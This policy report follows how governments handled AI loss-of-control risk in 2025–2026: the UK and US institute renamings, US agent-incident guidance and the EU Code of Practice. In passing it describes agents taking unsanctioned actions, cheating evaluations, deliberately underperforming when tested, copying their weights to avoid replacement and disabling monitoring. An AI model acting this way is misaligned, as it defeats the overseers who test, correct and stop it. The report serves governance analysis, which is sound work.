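Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the two priorities as AI's contribution to prosperity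 and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This puts the word "safe" back on the host's agenda, but "safe use" does not fit loss of control well, because people can lose control of a system even when its users are careful.

Members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, have asked the government to make extreme risks central to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and to aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. They argue that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the tools for evaluating and controlling them. The minister Albert Rösti wants to present Switzerland as a centre of research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. If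 the host's agenda matters as much as it seems to have in Paris, the parliamentarians will need to change it well before drafting of the summit statement starts.

The UN has taken up the subject outside this series of summits. In Geneva in July 2026, it opened the dialogue on AI governance that the Paris signatories had supported. Its news service presented the event as a discussion of how to avoid "catastrophic harm" (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). The UN also planned a safety summit with Barbados for late 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the organisers were responding to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also said that 135 countries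 had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

Gill's description is close to what the Bletchley signatories meant by "issues of control", but the organisers in Barbados did not plan to negotiate a text. New wording is more likely to come from a smaller group of governments. According to Head Topics, 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. About three times as many states joined the New Delhi declaration.

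## How the UK and US safety institutes were renamed, and what happened to their work

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June, the US Commerce Department announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute (UK AISI under either name) continued to study loss of control. CAISI's official task list does not mention the risk, but in October 2026 the centre helped write guidance on AI agents that break through human controls.

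Both bodies test frontier models for their governments. Neither is a regulator, and both rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, so the new names did not change any company's legal duties. The new names could still affect which dangers the staff looked for.

### The British announcement

The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute will focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are all misuse risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also promised a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release does not mention loss of control.

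Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said more when he announced the change that day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. According to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", so he evidently didn't think that only doomsayers worried about loss of control.

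Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) repeated the warning about risks from the models themselves and said the country must not ignore them, but he left out the word "catastrophic" and the sentence about human control. His letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has the same warning and omissions (Kyle, 2025). Members of Parliament who did not know the debate might have thought he meant ordinary malfunctions.

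Set beside the paper that founded the institute in 2023, the three main texts of February 2025 compare as follows:

| | Founding paper, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Kyle's speech, 14 February 2025 | Kyle's written statement, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
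| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed by name | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Bias | Listed | Excluded | Excluded | Left to other programmes |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Not mentioned | Named, and called catastrophic | Risks "from the models themselves" |

The press release alone would have misled readers about loss of control. The trade magazine Computing reported in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* that the institute would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

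The government replaced the loss-of-control wording with "security" in its press release, but Kyle kept it in his speech and, in a weaker form, in his statement to Parliament. Neither the founding paper nor any of these texts has legal force.

### Was it true that the work would not change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In his written statement, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security "from the start".

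The founding paper only partly supports them, because it included bias in the institute's remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four areas for the institute's first evaluations: capabilities that could help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and the paper also suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. In 2025 the government removed bias from the remit. Kyle told Parliament that his department was dealing with it through other programmes, such as a competition for technical solutions to discrimination. He may have been right that the institute's staff had never done much work on bias.

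In a review of the year's work, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name".

On loss of control, Kyle's claim holds up much better. The founding paper told testers to look for the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. It also said they might track whether AI could help create more powerful AI, since that could lead to very rapid advances. In its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said it wanted to test AI agents, systems that can plan and use tools with little supervision, because more autonomy brought more potential for harm. In early 2024, the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also appointed a research director for its work on societal impacts.

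On 11 March 2025, 25 days after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published its approach to finding technical solutions "for misuse and loss of control". In April it announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety, and in May it published a research agenda.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up its first two years of testing, has a chapter on loss of control. The tests behind it include three groups of autonomy tasks. The first covers precursors, the skills a system would need before it could do something hazardous. The second uses simplified research tasks to see whether AI could greatly speed up AI development, and the third uses simplified versions of the steps a system would take to copy itself across computers. The 2023 paper included both self-replication and AI that builds more powerful AI, so the staff were still working from the list ministers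 had given them before the renaming.

The autonomy tasks measure capability and not propensity, so a high score does not tell the testers whether a model would copy itself unasked.

According to its table of contents, the report has about five pages on loss of control, eight on the effects of AI on society, and eleven on capabilities and risks in "key domains". The institute's domains include cyber, chemistry and biology, which all matter for misuse. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but they suggest that loss of control was a substantial part of the institute's work, though not the largest. They also show that the institute kept researching AI's effects on society after the decision to exclude bias.

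Misuse gets more public attention than loss of control. Reporters who visited the UK institute in May 2026 watched four experts trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

During a routine evaluation of cyber misuse that summer, the AI Security Institute found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its test procedures and said the case pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm could arise even when nobody was deliberately misusing a model. A laboratory that gives capable agents hacking tasks has to deal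 with both cyberattacks and loss of control, even if a list of risks separates them.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. The stated aim was to speed up AI adoption across the civil service. The document does not mention risk, and the move does not seem to have altered the institute's remit. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", the wording it used in the Trends Report before the move.

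The institute could gain influence from being closer to the prime minister, though it already had some. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when the Trends Report came out, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The disadvantage is that the department now responsible for testing AI is also leading the effort to get civil servants to use AI. The old department had the same kind of conflict because it also promoted AI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the old department made sense because it brought related policies together.

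### The American announcement

The Trump administration almost kept the word "safety" in the US institute's name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen a draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without that word.

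Lutnick himself did not avoid the word "safe". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said at an awards ceremony on 27 May that people wanted somewhere to go and ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added, "we're not going to regulate it".

Lutnick complained mainly that regulation and censorship had been used "under the guise of national security", and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

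The statement gives CAISI six tasks: helping write voluntary standards, signing voluntary testing agreements with developers, comparing American and foreign AI systems, looking for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, coordinating testing with other agencies, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. None of the six mentions loss of control.

When it tests for national security risks, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" made work on loss of control harder to justify in June 2025, when researchers had seen worrying behaviour in laboratory experiments but the full risk was still hypothetical. However, "such as" leaves the list open, and a model that resisted being shut down on a military network would clearly threaten national security. CAISI's staff were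 therefore free to study loss of control, though nobody had instructed them to.

The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI's task would plainly cover a Chinese model that secretly sent its users' files to its maker, but it would not cover an American model that hid its actions from its American developer, although similar tests might catch both.

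### What CAISI has tested

Most of CAISI's published model assessments concern foreign competition. Since the renaming, it has assessed several DeepSeek models, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all Chinese, according to the publications list of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Before the renaming, the American and British institutes had published joint pre-release tests of two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude.

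CAISI still tests American models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024. Officials had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gave the aims as assessing frontier capabilities and improving AI security.

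Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that the new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Removing safeguards helps testers find out how much information about weapons a model can provide, because it no longer refuses to answer. It is less useful for learning how a model behaves in ordinary use, so checking whether the public version would deceive its operators requires testing that version as well.

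CAISI has done some work that is relevant to controlling AI. Its research blog has covered agents that cheat on evaluations, pursuing the score instead of the goal their developers intended. It also started an initiative meant to ensure that AI agents can function securely on behalf of their users. Both fit the 2025 task list, because an unreliable or insecure agent is a problem for standards and security whether or not anyone calls it loss of control.

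### A second American name

In September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It lists the same "demonstrable risks", which still do not include loss of control.

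The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people, including a program that suggests films. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at everything, and fears of losing control are greatest for systems of that kind. Nothing in the order suggests that the government chose the new name because of those fears. Trump wanted a term that captured the "limitless opportunities" of the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that changing the word did nothing about safety concerns.

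### The guidance of October 2026

The substantive change came on 16 October 2026, when CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits set by their operator, including limits meant "to ensure human oversight". This counts as loss-of-control wording, although the exact phrase does not appear.

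The definition is broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report because it includes cases where people easily regained control. For example, a significant unauthorised payment by an agent could count as an incident even if engineers shut the agent down a minute later. Apollo Research would probably call this a "deviation", the mildest of its three degrees.

The agencies also separated control incidents from misuse. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows instructions that a hacker hid on a web page, the agencies treat the hacker as the cause. The June 2025 statement had mentioned covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, whereas the October guidance concerns agents that depart from their instructions when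 no adversary is involved.

Much of the advice assumes that containment may fail. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should keep agents away from the logs and monitoring tools that record their behaviour, and make sure staff can stop the agents quickly. After an incident, developers should check that the shutdown mechanism works before restarting anything. If the incident happened during training, they should avoid a recovery procedure that reinforces the bad behaviour or teaches the model to hide it better.

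The last three practices deal with reporting. Companies should tell the people whose systems an agent has compromised, meet any legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. This gave CAISSI a role in collecting evidence about loss of control, but it cannot demand the reports. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance is mainly for organisations working with the most capable agents before release, often with reduced safeguards.

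Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is plausible, since courts often look to official guidance when they assess negligence, but the guidance would have only an indirect legal effect.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented the guidance as progress on a recommendation in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to add AI to the government's existing methods for responding to incidents. The White House had therefore given the centre a reason to study incidents well before the agent failures of 2026, though it had not specifically told the centre to study loss of control.

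### What "security" covers

The British government has used the word "security" in at least two senses. In its 2023 paper, it defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attacks by malicious actors, such as the theft of a model. It defined "AI safety" as preventing every kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and put both within the institute's scope. Under those definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would not study whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, because that does not involve an attack on the AI system. By 2025 ministers were using "security" much more broadly, to mean the security of the country and its citizens.

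Even in the broader sense, security work usually starts from a hostile person or state, which suits weapons, fraud and espionage. It covers a model's own conduct only if officials are willing to treat the model as a possible threat. For example, an agent might switch off a monitoring tool because the tool is slowing down its task. Any security team would investigate if a foreign hacker had told the agent to do this. If nobody had, the team might record a software fault and move on, even though the operator would still have lost sight of the agent.

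Kyle's remark about "the models themselves" shows that he was willing to treat models as a possible threat. When he said in the same speech, "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", he was instead explaining why the institute should test models from every country, not only American ones.

NIST's staff found the security approach too limited when they began to revise the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incidents. Ordinary cybersecurity rules treat the computer system as the target, but when people lose control of an AI system, that system is the source of the harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a guide in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants.

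Security engineers have tools that help against loss of control. Restricting an agent's access to files and networks limits the damage it can do, whether it is acting for a criminal or on its own, so the October guidance draws heavily on established cybersecurity practice. But those tools don't show whether a model is inclined to resist correction, and finding that out takes tests designed for the purpose.

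They also do little about passive loss of control, because people can gradually stop checking an agent's decisions even when it follows every instruction and stays within every limit. The October definition would miss this case because the agent did only what it was told. A list of threats from hostile actors would also miss it. The 2023 founding paper did not clearly cover it either, since its passage on loss of control is about deception, replication and resistance to intervention.

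### Did the new names protect the work or narrow it?

The case that the new name protected the institute's work is stronger in the United States. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and Axios reported that the institute had been "bracing for changes" since he took office. Yet it kept most of its functions. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same", while Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the change "major" but said the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the outcome. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed the survival of the "core mission" to support from both parties, industry and the public.

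By May 2026 the centre had testing agreements with five large developers, up from two. It also kept working with its British counterpart, and in July the two published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model released that month.

The centre may have survived because companies and the security agencies found it useful, whatever it was called. Until a few days before the announcement, officials were ready to keep "Safety" in its title and give it largely the same duties, so keeping the word apparently would not have closed the centre.

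Britain's institute was in less danger. The government had said in 2023 that it would keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024 to 2025 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. Dropping bias and free speech from its remit may still have helped the institute's relations with Washington, where Vice President Vance and others were attacking what they saw as ideological bias in AI. British ministers never gave this as a reason, and said the new name matched what the public would expect such a body to do.

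Critics of the British change thought "security" was too narrow. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected comments from the institute's LinkedIn page arguing that safety covers a broader range of concerns. It also quoted the technology site The Register, which joked that people could enjoy "biased, racist AI" as long as they did not use it for terrorism or sex crimes. The critics were right about bias, which the government said the institute would not focus on, but any who assumed that loss of control had also been dropped were wrong. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), by an OECD analyst, says instead that the new name reflects "a broader mandate" covering both safety and security, but both had been in scope since 2023.

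The new names seem to have mattered less for work on loss of control than the instructions that came with them. Kyle described loss of control as part of the British institute's work in the same speech that renamed it, and the institute's scientists published on the subject within a month. Lutnick gave CAISI a list of tasks that did not mention loss of control, and the centre's clearest document on it came more than 16 months later, after AI agents had caused real incidents.

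The international network of these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST and UK AISI now both call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name no longer suited two of its leading members, and the new one doesn't commit any member to a view on which risks matter. Members have kept meeting, most recently in Seoul, and they publish advice on how to measure AI systems. Better measurement would improve tests for loss of control as much as any other tests, but each government decides whether to test for loss of control.

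In both countries that decision is easy to reverse, because a British minister or the US commerce secretary could end the work without repealing a law. No British law on frontier AI requires the country's institute to study loss of control, and CAISI will have no statutory mandate unless Congress passes one of the bills that would give it one.

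## EU simplification and the rules for general-purpose models

Between February 2025 and July 2026 the European Union withdrew one proposed AI law and delayed much of another in the name of simpler rules, but it kept loss of control of AI among the risks it addresses. In July 2025 independent experts working for the EU finished a Code of Practice that defines loss of control and sets out what companies should do about it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet the legal duties underlying the Code.

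### What simplification changed

On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output, so that the victim did not have to prove how the software worked.

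The directive would have made it easier for future victims to get compensation for harm of any kind. Its withdrawal removed no wording about loss of control, and no duty in force, because the directive had never become law. Victims can still use the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and which member states had to adopt by December 2026.

Companies and some governments then asked for a delay to the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025.

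The Commission made concessions on the rules for high-risk systems in November 2025, when it published the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

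High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software for sorting job applications. The duties for such uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley also lists simplification measures and clarifications of the Act's scope among the changes. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two prohibitions added by the Omnibus, which cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026.

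The Omnibus postponed but did not delete one duty that concerns human control. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand, override and stop them, and can stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Such over-trust is close to passive loss of control, which few other official texts deal with. An employer whose recruiters approve every recommendation from a screening program will have 16 months longer before this duty applies to the program.

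The Omnibus left the rules on systemic risk in place. The Commission did not propose amending Articles 51 to 55, which specify the models covered and the duties of their providers (the companies that develop and offer them). The final law does not seem to have changed the substance either. Three days after the law took effect, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed loss of control among the risks that providers must address and mentioned "AI acting outside human control" as a recent public concern. Within a month, Commission officials were questioning companies under Article 55.

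The Omnibus even gave more oversight to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office now oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

### From recital 110 to the Code of Practice

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention loss of control. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, has the capabilities needed to be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess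 and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Legislators gave "issues of control" as an example of systemic risk in Recital 110 of the AI Act, so a company would find it hard to argue that loss of control is too speculative to count. But the recital does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills that gap. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cites recital 110 and "international approaches" as grounds for requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Apart from loss of control, these risks are mainly about people who use a model to do harm. Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led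 one of the working groups.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories can still be challenged, because the chapter states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### The Code's definition

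Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...".

The three abilities are joined by "or", so losing any one of them seems to be enough. For example, a model would count if engineers could still switch it off but could no longer retrain it because it had learned to hide its behaviour during training. The loss does not have to be hard to reverse either, because the Code treats that as only one of several features that can contribute to making a risk systemic.

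Much depends on the word "reliably", which is not defined. Few people would call a model controllable if it ignored one shutdown command in ten, but it is unclear whether one in a million would be too many. "Humans" is also vague, because a customer may be unable to stop an agent that its developer can still stop. Openly released models are harder still to classify, because a developer cannot modify or switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can still switch off their own copies, so the drafters probably did not mean to treat every open release as a loss of control, but the wording is ambiguous.

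The definition has no minimum level of damage. Samwald and colleagues partly make up for this by saying that readers should use the Act's definition of systemic risk in cases of doubt. That would exclude, for example, a chatbot that once answers in the wrong language.

A second sentence lists possible sources of the risk: a model might pursue aims that differ from what people want, reason about itself, copy or improve itself, deceive people, resist attempts to change its goals, seek power, or build and improve AI systems on its own. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs, so a model can deceive people without intending to. Its example is a model that detects a test and deliberately scores badly. Separate lists cover the capabilities, propensities and circumstances that providers should consider for every risk. These three categories correspond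 closely to the three conditions for active loss of control in the Safety Report.

Passive loss of control fits the definition less well. People who no longer check a model's decisions can still stop it, at least at first. Every source of risk in the definition is also a property or behaviour of the model, and the level of human oversight appears only in the general list of circumstances.

### How the wording changed between drafts

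The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before finishing the Code on 10 July 2025. In the first draft, they described loss of control in one short line, as the inability to control powerful autonomous AI. They listed the use of models to automate AI research as a separate risk.

The third draft had a much longer definition, but it covered only autonomous models and only cases that might lead to large-scale threats or to another systemic risk. The final version replaced both conditions with the three abilities. It also listed the autonomous creation and improvement of AI as a possible source of loss of control, so that subject lost its separate entry but stayed in the text.

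On the whole, the drafters strengthened the definition while the American government and the Paris signatories were dropping the subject. They gave less weight to large-scale discrimination. It was on the first draft's list of risks that the Code's signatories had to treat as systemic, but in the final Code it is only an example of what they should consider when looking for further risks.

### What a provider has to do about this one risk

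A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether its models are safe enough. For each of the four risks, the company estimates when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it internally.

The company then has to describe ways people might lose control of its model. It cannot skip this step by arguing that the risk is far-fetched, because the Code already lists loss of control as a risk. For example, an agent might copy its own weights to a rented server after learning that a newer model will replace it.

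The tests that follow must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They can examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Testers must reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. According to Samwald and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside testers must also take part, unless the company has looked for qualified ones and found none, or the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. Any model on the market before the Code came out can serve as that comparison if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

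The company next estimates how probable and severe the harm would be, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, for example because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do.

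Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. This goes well beyond the reporting duty in Biden's order, which did not stop a company from releasing a model.

Safeguards against loss of control might include removing training data that encourages undesirable behavior, monitoring the model's outputs, and making its reasoning easier to read. The Code's security rules also treat the model as a possible insider threat, along with disgruntled employees, so companies have to isolate models to make it harder for them to copy themselves to outside systems.

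Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside testers. If a company acts in good faith and sends a shorter report straight away, the office can let it send the full one up to 15 business days late. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

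After a serious incident, the deadline depends on the kind of harm:

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

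The incident reporting rules have no separate category for loss of control. If a model breaks into another company's servers, its developer must report it within five days because that is a cyberattack. A model that disables its monitoring software but is caught before it does any harm would probably count as a near miss. The company might then have to revise its risk assessment and its report on the model, but the incident deadlines would not apply. The American guidance of October 2026 also invites companies to report near misses, separately and voluntarily.

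### Where the company's own judgement decides

Companies that follow the Code define risk tiers, but the Code does not specify where to set them. Suppose one company sets its first tier for self-replication at a model that can copy itself to an unguarded server, and another sets it at a model that can do so while security staff are trying to stop it. A model that can do only the first would reach a tier at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could be following the Code if they gave good reasons for their choices.

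A company can still release a model that reaches a tier. It decides in advance which safeguards each tier requires and later judges whether they work. It also sets the safety margin and chooses the outside testers, though they must be qualified and financially independent.

The tiers can miss part of the risk of losing control. Companies must base them on what a model can do, but including what it tends to do (its propensities) is optional: they "may additionally" do so. This suits biological weapons, where the danger depends largely on how much the model can help somebody. But propensity is one of the three conditions for loss of control, and a company could set tiers that ignore it. A model that often deceived its testers would then stay in the lowest tier if its other skills were modest. The company would still have to report the deception to the AI Office, and would find it hard to explain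 why the deception had not affected the model's tier.

The AI Office can limit this freedom. It sees each company's reasons and evidence, and the Code requires companies to match the state of the art, so an unusually lax tier should stand out once several companies have submitted their frameworks. But the company makes the first judgement, and the office has to find fault with it afterwards.

### Who signed and who refused

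The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A week after its chief executive joined the call for a two-year pause, Mistral announced that it would sign. It evidently found the Code acceptable, or at least better than proving compliance some other way.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control, but rejected the rest, singling out the copyright rules as overreach. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories when the duties began in August 2025.

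Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. The Act does not mention tiers, 20-day evaluations or samples of model output. But Article 55 is so general that any practical guide to it would have to add detail. Kaplan did not single out loss of control in making the complaint. Meta still has the same legal duties, but by refusing to sign the Code it gave up a ready-made way of showing that it meets them.

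### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties had applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The maximum fine for breaking the new ban on AI-made intimate images is 7%.

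Models that were on the market before August 2025 have longer to adapt. The procedure for other models was in place almost at once, when an implementing regulation took effect on 10 August. The regulation, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how companies must give officials access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts and runs cases that may end in a fine.

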